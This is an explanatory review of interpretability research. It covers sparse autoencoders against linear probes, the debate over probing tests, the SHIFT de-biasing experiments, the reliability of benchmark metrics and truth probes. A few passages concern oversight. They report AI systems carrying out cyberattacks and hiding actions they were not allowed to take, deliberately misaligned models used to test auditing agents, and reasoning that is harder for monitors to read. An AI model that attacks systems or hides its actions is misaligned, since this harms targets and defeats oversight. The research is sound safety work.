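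The methods rank differently in the two columns. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. Using labelled examples to choose a latent greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A bad score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about performance on the other.

The autoencoders' poor scores were partly due to bad labels. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, and these tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a latent's description is wrong, the test scores the latent on a concept it does not represent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents by matching them to the topic tags users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. For several forums, the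 autoencoder's steering score was about as good as the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

That comparison with LoRA favors the autoencoder, because the LoRA score came from different concepts. The forum topics were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them than on the original concepts. However, the new labels closed most of the gap between autoencoders and prompting on the rating for whether the concept appeared in the response, which is good evidence that the old labels were part of the problem.

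Labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a newer test called CLaS-Bench, researchers tried to control which language a model writes in. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on an autoencoder's latents. The two versions used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the full difference.

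### Which claims the tests address

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish three claims that researchers often conflate: that an autoencoder is useful for a task, that its latents have accurate descriptions, and that its latents correspond to what the language model computes. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The experiments mostly tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful. They are strong evidence against the claim that current autoencoders usually improve a classifier when researchers already know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. They also count against the idea that probes built on a few latents generalise better, although that evidence comes from fewer tasks. The steering results are less settled because they depend heavily on the labels.

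The probing experiments did not change the model's activations, so they did not test whether the model uses the concepts that its latents seem to represent. A latent could match something the model uses and still be a poor detector of a category that people defined. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their autoencoders had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept. The steering experiments did change activations, but they measured control over the output and did not show how the model normally produces it.

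The main comparisons also did not test discovery, since each began with a concept the researchers had already chosen. Marks, the Anthropic researcher, thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in a related situation, where researchers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. The experiments with faulty datasets came closest to testing discovery. Autoencoders helped in those experiments, but simpler methods could find the same problems.

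The most ambitious hope for autoencoders was that they would produce a complete list of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hoped their method would be a step towards such a list, which might let developers guarantee that a model would not do dangerous things such as deceiving people. But the probe trained on reconstructions did worse because the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent, so its latents could not be a complete account of what the activations contained.

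## Does failure at probing count against sparse autoencoders?

The probing failures count against using current autoencoders to build classifiers for concepts that researchers can already label. They are weaker evidence that autoencoders find the wrong concepts, because even a perfect autoencoder might fail the same test. Defenders have proposed two fairer tests. In one, a person uses the meanings of latents to decide which ones to remove, but deleting certain words worked about as well on the main example. The other tests whether autoencoders can discover concepts that nobody specified in advance. Early results there are better but harder to score.

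### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

The main argument took place on X after Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results in March 2025. Marks copied it into the comments under the team's post. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, said he was excited about unsupervised learning because it was "the only way to actually learn something new". Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people had originally hoped autoencoders would do more than find things no one had thought to look for. They had also wanted autoencoders to represent concepts crisply and, ideally, to break activations down completely. Nanda thought that first hope was still promising, though a weaker claim on its own, and said the team had tested the others.

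Marks disagreed that probing had tested sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that probes restricted to a few latents would do better on unfamiliar prompts. That prediction assumed both that the autoencoder had found the right concepts and that classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few such concepts. Marks thought the experiment really tested the second assumption, which isn't specific to autoencoders. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even with a perfect decomposition.

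Suppose an ideal autoencoder has separate latents for weapons, poisons, fraud, threats and a hundred other things that can make a request harmful. A probe limited to 20 latents has to ignore most of these things, so it may miss a new kind of harmful request, while an ordinary probe can give some weight to all of them. The autoencoder would then do worse in the comparison even though nothing was wrong with its latents.

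Smith and colleagues had come to share this doubt about their own test. They began to doubt it after the result, but they were arguing for less work on autoencoders at the time, so they had little reason to explain away the autoencoders' failure.

However, the objection does not explain why an ordinary probe with no limit on the number of latents also did worse when the team trained it on the autoencoder's reconstruction. Marks accepted that anyone who had expected better reconstruction should think less of autoencoders in particular.

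Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason he changed his mind, alongside the failures on other practical tasks. Researchers had also found defects in the latents, such as missing concepts and latents that did not activate on text where they should have. The few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. Marks's objection to sparse probing does not explain these other problems. But some of the failed uses also began with a concept a researcher had chosen, so they were not entirely separate evidence.

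Nanda also argued that detecting harmful intent is worth doing, so failing at it was "still a knock against SAEs" whatever the reason. This is a good reply to anyone who defends autoencoders as practical tools, but it does not answer Marks's point about whether the latents are the right ones.

Nanda's last argument was that the large gap between autoencoders and linear probes suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. He would have been happy if they had come close. He allowed that harmful intent might not be a "true concept" for the model. In that case, an autoencoder without a latent for it would have been working correctly, so the gap alone cannot show that the autoencoder failed. According to Smith and colleagues, the gap was also much smaller for probes that used five or more latents, although these still transferred less well to unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe.

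### Is a linear probe an interpretability method?

Marks also argued that the autoencoders had lost to a simpler method from outside interpretability. He does not count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to classify inputs and never examine the direction it has learned. He concluded that people need interpretability as a whole less than they had thought, not that autoencoders are a bad way of doing it.

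Marks thought a strong baseline could show that the autoencoder's success on a task was less impressive than it had looked, and that tasks suited to interpretability are rarer than people had hoped. How strongly it supports each conclusion depends on the baseline. In an auditing exercise where investigators searched for a model's hidden flaw, searching text by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders. Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability was less necessary. But when researchers used linear probes to find accidental patterns in a dataset, he thought this was arguably interpretability too, so the result mostly shifted credit from one interpretability method to another.

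Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He still thought autoencoders had delivered too little for the effort researchers had put into them.

Marks's distinction is reasonable, but it is a weak defense of autoencoders. If interpretability is less useful than people believed, autoencoders probably are too. Someone who needs to detect harmful requests should use the method that works better, whichever field it belongs to.

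### The advantage of having labels

A commenter under the DeepMind post objected that the comparison was unfair. If researchers have clean examples with and without a concept, training a linear probe directly searches for the direction that best separates them. The commenter called the probe "in some sense the optimal tool for the job". An autoencoder learns its latents without information about which concept will be tested. It also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the activations do. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) also uses this loss of information to explain the poor probing results.

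These points follow from how the two methods work, so they do not depend on the bad result. But Smith and colleagues had already expected linear probes to do better on familiar prompts, so they were more interested in unfamiliar ones. Having less information could help there. If an autoencoder drops an accidental pattern found in the training data, a probe on its latents could generalise better than a probe on the original activations.

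The commenter had a separate explanation for the unfamiliar prompts. The model might have its own concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", that largely but not entirely overlaps with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An autoencoder that had correctly found the model's concept would still make mistakes on the benchmark. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea would help the general predict their behaviour, but it might not help much in getting them to follow the general's own.

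The commenter therefore suggested using latents to predict the model's behaviour, such as predicting a refusal when the model has processed only part of the prompt. This objection is more useful because an autoencoder could fail the proposed test. The test would still need a linear probe as a baseline, since researchers could train one on examples of the model refusing and complying.

### Letting a person choose the latents

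Marks later clarified that he was objecting to experiments that only restrict a probe to a small set of latents. He thought a test was fair if a person used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier could use. The autoencoder would then offer parts that a person can inspect and remove, which an ordinary probe lacks.

Marks's standard predates the DeepMind result. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, introduced a method of this kind, called SHIFT. Researchers first find the latents that most affect a classifier's decisions. A person then inspects them and judges which are irrelevant to the task. The researchers switch those latents off and can train the classifier further without them.

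They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell nurses from professors. In the training data, a person's gender perfectly predicted their profession, but in the test data the two were unrelated, so a probe that relied on gender would do badly.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a follow-up that compared SHIFT with simpler approaches. The table combines the original results with the new ones. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession it handled worst, where the post reports that figure.

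| Method | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data, no correction | 63 | – |
| Unbiased training data | 93 | – |
| Switching off all 55 latents chosen with SHIFT | 88.5 | 76 |
| Switching off only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Switching off only the other 45 latents | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93 | – |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
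| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | – |

The embedding latents come from the start of the model, before it has used each token's context. Switching off just these ten gave most of the benefit. SHIFT therefore seemed to work largely by removing information about individual words such as "she".

Researchers could do that without an autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data and trained an ordinary probe on the rest. It reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with further training. The result depends on the layer probed, and on layer 4, which the original experiment used, deleting words gave only 86.5 per cent. But anyone using the simpler method could choose the better layer.

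Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had expected and that he was now less confident SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still believed in the argument for SHIFT, and thought its main strength was that people could use it to remove a known bias without labelled data that isolates that bias. Deleting words doesn't need such data either, but it only works when a concept is tied to particular words. Marks gave the example of an AI system that might be telling people either what it thinks is true or what they already believe, which nobody could separate by deleting a list of words.

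It is unclear whether SHIFT can separate them. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that people might defend SHIFT by imagining cases where it would work and deleting words would not. But if SHIFT had succeeded only because it did much the same thing as deleting gendered words, it might fail in those cases too. The commenter thought only further experiments could settle this. Later studies have tried similar methods on more complex datasets with promising results, although *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes their settings as "fairly toy".

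A participant in the DeepMind discussion also doubted that the situation Marks had in mind would come up often, since interpretability takes a lot of work and people could spend that effort collecting the missing data instead. Marks's preferred test is fair, and he chose it in advance, but the Bias in Bios results do not show that anyone needs an autoencoder to pass it.

### Judging autoencoders by what they discover

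Peng and colleagues propose a different standard. They accept that sparse autoencoders have often lost to simpler methods at acting on known concepts, but argue that autoencoders are strong at discovering unknown ones. Probing and steering require a method to detect or produce a concept the researcher supplies, whereas discovery requires it to find a concept that answers the researcher's question. A familiar concept can still be unknown in this sense. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

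The proposal is only partly independent of the bad results. A linear probe would need a labelled concept for training however well autoencoders had scored, and Nanda listed discovery among the original hopes for autoencoders. But Peng and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they sorted the successes and failures into two groups. New experiments would better test whether the distinction predicts where autoencoders will succeed. Peng and colleagues do not treat the division as absolute, and they mention increasingly positive results with known concepts.

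The proposal is also less ambitious than the complete decomposition some had wanted, since an autoencoder can suggest some useful concepts while missing many others. One participant in the DeepMind discussion had compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Clustering can give researchers a quick first impression of their data, but it often draws boundaries in odd places, and a supervised method will usually do better once they know what they are looking for. Marks, who already saw autoencoders as a rough tool, was happy with this description.

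But Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated, so he would not judge sparse autoencoders mainly by discovery. In the Bias in Bios test, the researchers already knew that gender was the problem, so Peng and colleagues' scheme would class the test as acting on a known concept. The two defences of autoencoders therefore lead to different tests, and success on one would not make up for failure on the other.

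### How to score a discovery

Peng and colleagues' clearest example comes from earlier work led by Movva, one of the paper's lead authors. The researchers wanted to know what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole pieces of text, and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each selected latent in words, and each description became a hypothesis that headlines containing that concept get more engagement.

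The sparse autoencoder method was scored by how many of its hypotheses were statistically significant and how helpful people found them. It did better than all the baselines, which included asking a language model for hypotheses, grouping the headlines by topic, and selecting features directly from the embeddings without an autoencoder.

This kind of test is less sensitive to unreliable latents than probing, where every error in a latent lowers the score. Once researchers have a hypothesis about a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept themselves and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. But the experiment was about headlines and their readers, so it is good evidence that autoencoders can help analyse text and little evidence that they reveal how a language model works.

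Their other main example does concern a model's internal workings. Anthropic's researchers used methods closely related to sparse autoencoders to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet about a hungry man who grabs a carrot. A latent for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second line, which ends with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it with causal interventions. The interventions support the finding, but they don't show that researchers needed these methods to make it.

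One way to compare discovery methods is to test whether they help find a problem that researchers have planted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The researchers know what is wrong with the model, so they can score the agents' answers. Kantamneni had led the negative probing study, and Marks is also a co-author of the 2026 paper.

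A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. This shows that researchers can compare a discovery tool with other methods on a question with a known answer, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The result doesn't count as a success for sparse autoencoders, which work differently.

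Discovery also needs a check for false positives. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a famous brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. They argue that researchers should test findings against meaningful alternative explanations. For an autoencoder, one useful comparison would be to run the same analysis on a random network. If the latents look just as convincing there, their appearance is poor evidence that they reflect something the real model learned.

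### How the research teams changed their own goals

The DeepMind team later changed its standard for interpretability research in general. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards directly solving problems that matter for AI safety. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team would ground its work in proxy tasks it could test on current models. This is close to the standard the team had applied to autoencoders when it tried to use them to detect harmful requests.

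Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now gives more attention to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is also studying how models think at different levels of abstraction.

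Some of Lindsey's reasons are unrelated to whether the earlier approach was working. AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Anthropic had found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

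But the team was also responding to its own results. Lindsey acknowledged that it had proven difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A team can reasonably change its goals for both kinds of reason. The change would be misleading if the team presented success at monitoring as success at the original goal, but Lindsey was open about the difficulty. The new goal also has a deadline, so failure is easier to recognise than it was for a long-term programme aimed at complete understanding.

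The team's decision was about the goal of full understanding and was not a judgment on sparse autoencoders or the probing tests. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and included preliminary work on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

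## Can the metrics for sparse autoencoders themselves be tested?

Researchers can test a metric by running it several times on the same sparse autoencoder, checking whether its scores rise during training, or applying it to artificial activations whose true features they know. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports all three tests for a widely used set of metrics. Probing, which defenders of autoencoders dispute most, did best, and two metrics adapted from the kind of test that defenders prefer did worst. Other researchers have found that partly random autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones on some metrics, so a high score can be weak evidence too.

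### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a set of eight metrics, and used it to compare more than 200 autoencoders. Chanin, a co-author of the benchmark, audited five of its metrics and a newer version of one of them.

In sparse probing, researchers train a classifier on only the k latents that best separate examples with and without a concept. High accuracy with a small k suggests that the autoencoder has concentrated the concept in a few latents. The original version uses five datasets on subjects such as professions, languages and news topics. The newer version uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues compiled, and tunes each classifier more carefully.

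In automated interpretation, one language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of its predictions.

RAVEL tests whether editing a sparse autoencoder's latents can change one fact a model gives about an entity without changing others. To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, researchers learn which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and put the altered activation back into the model. The overall score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

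Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues used to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions. Researchers set the N latents most closely associated with gender to zero, then test the classifier on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

(A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. In the original SHIFT experiment, these figures were 63, 88.5 and 93 per cent, which would give a score of 25.5/30, or 0.85.

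Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions with a probe for each. Researchers remove the N latents that matter most to one profession's probe. The TPP score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall for the other probes, so a high score means the probes depend on separate latents.

Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason to add SCR and TPP. Changing a few latents can alter a model's output even if many others also carry the concept, but setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if researchers have found all the latents that carry it.

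The choice of metrics affected which design looked best. Matryoshka autoencoders learn several nested dictionaries at once, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. They were slightly worse at reconstruction than some other designs, but they did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP, at the usual levels of sparsity.

### Repeating the same test

Chanin ran each metric five times on one autoencoder for the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Only the random choices within the test changed between runs, such as which examples it used, so any difference between the scores was noise. The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation also given as a percentage of the average score.

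| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Noise (%) | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
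| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap that a researcher should trust after testing two autoencoders once each. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√2. The usual 95 per cent test multiplies that standard deviation by 2.78 instead of 1.96, because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the threshold is about 3.93s. For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009 and the threshold is about 0.035. If one autoencoder scores 0.72 and another scores 0.74, the researcher can't tell which is better. With the 113 tasks, the threshold for one latent falls to 0.004.

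Retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point adds further variation. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, with three training runs for each. Only seven of the 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. Four were basic measurements such as mean squared error, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and the 113-task probing metric with one or five latents. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings for autoencoders with very different designs, but the average correlation between their rankings of these similar versions was only 0.08. Developers often compare designs that differ about this little, so some of the improvements they report may be due to chance.

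Mean squared error separated the autoencoders most clearly, but it isn't necessarily the best measure of their quality. Chanin points out that a metric can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four autoencoders that differed more from each other, scoring each one repeatedly during training on 1.5 billion tokens of text. Two were Matryoshka autoencoders, and two used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the strongest latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately. If training improves an autoencoder, its scores on a good metric should rise as training proceeds.

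Most of the metrics did rise, but SCR and TPP fell for all four autoencoders when Chanin removed 500 latents. With 10 removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose when Chanin removed 10 latents or fewer and fell at 50 or more.

Chanin regards these falls as a clear sign that something is wrong with the metrics. The falls are a strong warning, but training directly improves only reconstruction and sparsity, so it could in principle make an autoencoder worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries often did worse on SCR, and suspected that single concepts were splitting across several latents. To show that a metric is wrong, researchers need autoencoders whose quality they can measure in another way.

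### Artificial activations with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations for testing these metrics. The version Chanin used has 16,384 features, each with its own direction. Each activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength, plus a constant. Features vary in how often they are active, and some can be active only when a broader "parent" feature is.

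Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so Chanin expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. To measure true quality, Chanin paired latents with features and calculated how closely their directions matched. A second measure compared when the latents and features were active.

Chanin then made artificial versions of three metrics. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is active. Combinations of features represent human concepts that do not correspond to a single feature, such as the letter L in either upper or lower case. Chanin could not test automated interpretation and RAVEL this way because they need real language.

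The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 35 autoencoders matched their ranking by direction. A correlation of +1 means the order was the same, and −1 means it was reversed. The columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
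| Sparse probing, combinations of learned features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked quality at every setting, but it distinguished poorly between good autoencoders and better ones. With 16 latents, nearly all the autoencoders detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their directions varied widely in how closely they matched the true ones.

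SCR's correlation at the standard setting was as good as some of those for probing. The evidence against SCR at that setting is that it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Someone who wants to excuse a bad score needs an example like this, where an autoencoder that works perfectly still scores badly.

One possible explanation is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect autoencoder may need only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so removing ten would also take out some that the classifier needs. This could also explain why SCR penalised better autoencoders more heavily when Chanin removed hundreds of latents.

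The evidence on TPP is less consistent. With 500 latents removed, its scores fell during training on the real model but correlated with quality on the artificial data. However, TPP also correlated with quality when Chanin tested it on rare features that the autoencoders were not expected to learn, which suggests it was partly measuring something else.

These results depend on the properties of the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Those checks used only five trained autoencoders each, so the exact figures are uncertain. The artificial activations were also built to fit the theory behind sparse autoencoders, which a language model's activations may not do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an autoencoder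 design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

Artificial data also provide a direct test of reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features with widely varying frequencies and trained autoencoders with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Four designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. They assumed in this test that features occur independently, but found a similar gap between reconstruction and recovery on SynthSAEBench, where features are related.

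### Autoencoders with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder could score if parts of it were random. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, but training can still change which inputs activate it.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random. Training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
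- In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The table shows scores averaged over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each baseline uses the random initialisation method that worked best for it.

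| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90.

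Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, but no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all of them. Across the designs, models and layers they tested, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. They were better at reconstruction in all 30.

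The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can turn a latent considerably towards a real concept. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the original direction plus 0.6 times a new, perpendicular one. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681, so the high scores did not depend mainly on the looser limit.

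The frozen decoder is a weak control for probing because probing never uses the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling an autoencoder's decoder so that each latent had the wrong direction. The scores for probing and automated interpretation hardly changed, while SCR and TPP fell to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing can therefore miss a serious fault that SCR, TPP and RAVEL detect.

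The frozen encoder is a better control for probing because it randomises the part that probing uses. It scored 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained autoencoder. Guessing would score 0.5, so the frozen encoder achieved more than 60 per cent of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept fairly well by chance.

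Researchers can also randomise the language model and train an autoencoder on its meaningless activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that these autoencoders and those trained on real models often had similar scores for automated interpretation and reconstruction. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this with one model, they found a clearer difference on probing and SCR, but TPP was higher for the random model. They cautioned that probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with, which makes TPP scores hard to compare.

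Another check is whether two training runs produce similar latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares that similarity with the similarity expected from random dictionaries. In some experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the learned directions were barely more similar across runs than expected by chance.

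These controls mainly show that good scores are weaker evidence than they seem, which is not a reason to discount an autoencoder's bad scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Comparing autoencoders with a dictionary built by hand

Random baselines show what score an autoencoder can reach with little meaningful learning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) makes the opposite comparison, between autoencoders and a dictionary that researchers built using knowledge of the task.

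They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this and what information they use: the repeated name, the other name and the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues made a vector for each possible value. For example, the vector for "Mary" as the answer is

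u_Mary = E[a | answer is Mary] − E[a]

where a is an activation and E means an average over sentences. To change the answer from Mary to Alex, they subtracted u_Mary from the activation and added u_Alex. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with an activation taken from a sentence where Alex really was the answer.

For the sparse autoencoders, a search chose at most two latents to remove or add. In one version of the test, the latents did not have to match the researchers' categories, so an autoencoder could organise the information differently and still pass. This addresses a common worry about tests built on human concepts. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because replacing nearly all of it would work even if the autoencoder had separated nothing.

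The basic autoencoder design was markedly worse than the handmade dictionary, but TopK and another newer design were competitive with it. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder was significantly worse than a trained one. This is consistent with the low RAVEL score that Korznikov and colleagues found for their own frozen decoder on Gemma.

This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, and it came from a test they could have failed. But the successful autoencoders were trained on activations from this task, and the sentences followed a few templates. The method also requires researchers to work out in advance what information the model uses, which they can rarely do for more open-ended tasks.

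### What this means for the dispute over probing

Chanin's results make it harder to argue that probing scores have little to do with autoencoder quality. On the artificial data, autoencoders that had learned the true features better usually made better probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that autoencoders made poor probes on such data, as they do on real models. A mismatch between human concepts and a language model's own therefore probably does not fully explain the poor results.

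Chanin measured noise on autoencoders from three families of language models, but the tests of training and of similar designs used only Gemma 2 2B. Even a metric that passed every check could be misleading on a real model, because we don't have a list of the model's true features.

A narrower form of Marks's objection also still applies. Chanin compared autoencoders with one another, while the disputed experiments compared them with ordinary linear probes. A metric could rank autoencoders correctly even if the best possible one would perform worse than a linear probe. Researchers could test this directly by comparing the perfect autoencoder for the artificial data with a linear probe. The autoencoder could not do worse on a concept that matches one of its features, because one latent would be active exactly when the concept was present. It might still do worse on a concept that combines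 many features, as harmful intent might.

The poor results for SCR and TPP are awkward for defenders who prefer tests like SHIFT, but they do not refute SHIFT. SCR removes a fixed number of latents without human judgement. Karvonen and colleagues found that the latents it chose generally fitted the target concept, but SCR can still remove too many.

The results also weaken the case for one new design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, because part of that case came from SCR and TPP. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on sparse probing and RAVEL, so developers still have some reason to prefer them.

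## What do accuracy and causal intervention each show about a truth probe?

Sparse autoencoders mostly failed to beat linear probes, but researchers disagree about how to score the probes too. Accuracy is evidence about whether a model's activations contain information about truth, while a causal intervention tests whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes what the model treats as true. A probe can do well on one test and badly on the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared two kinds of probe with similar accuracy and found that one had about five times the causal effect of the other. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones.

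### Reading a direction and pushing along it

Truth probes are attractive because a model can give a false answer even when its activations contain information about the right one. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on questions designed around common misconceptions. Probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at producing true answers. The comparison favors the probes because judging a given answer is easier than writing one, but the gap is large.

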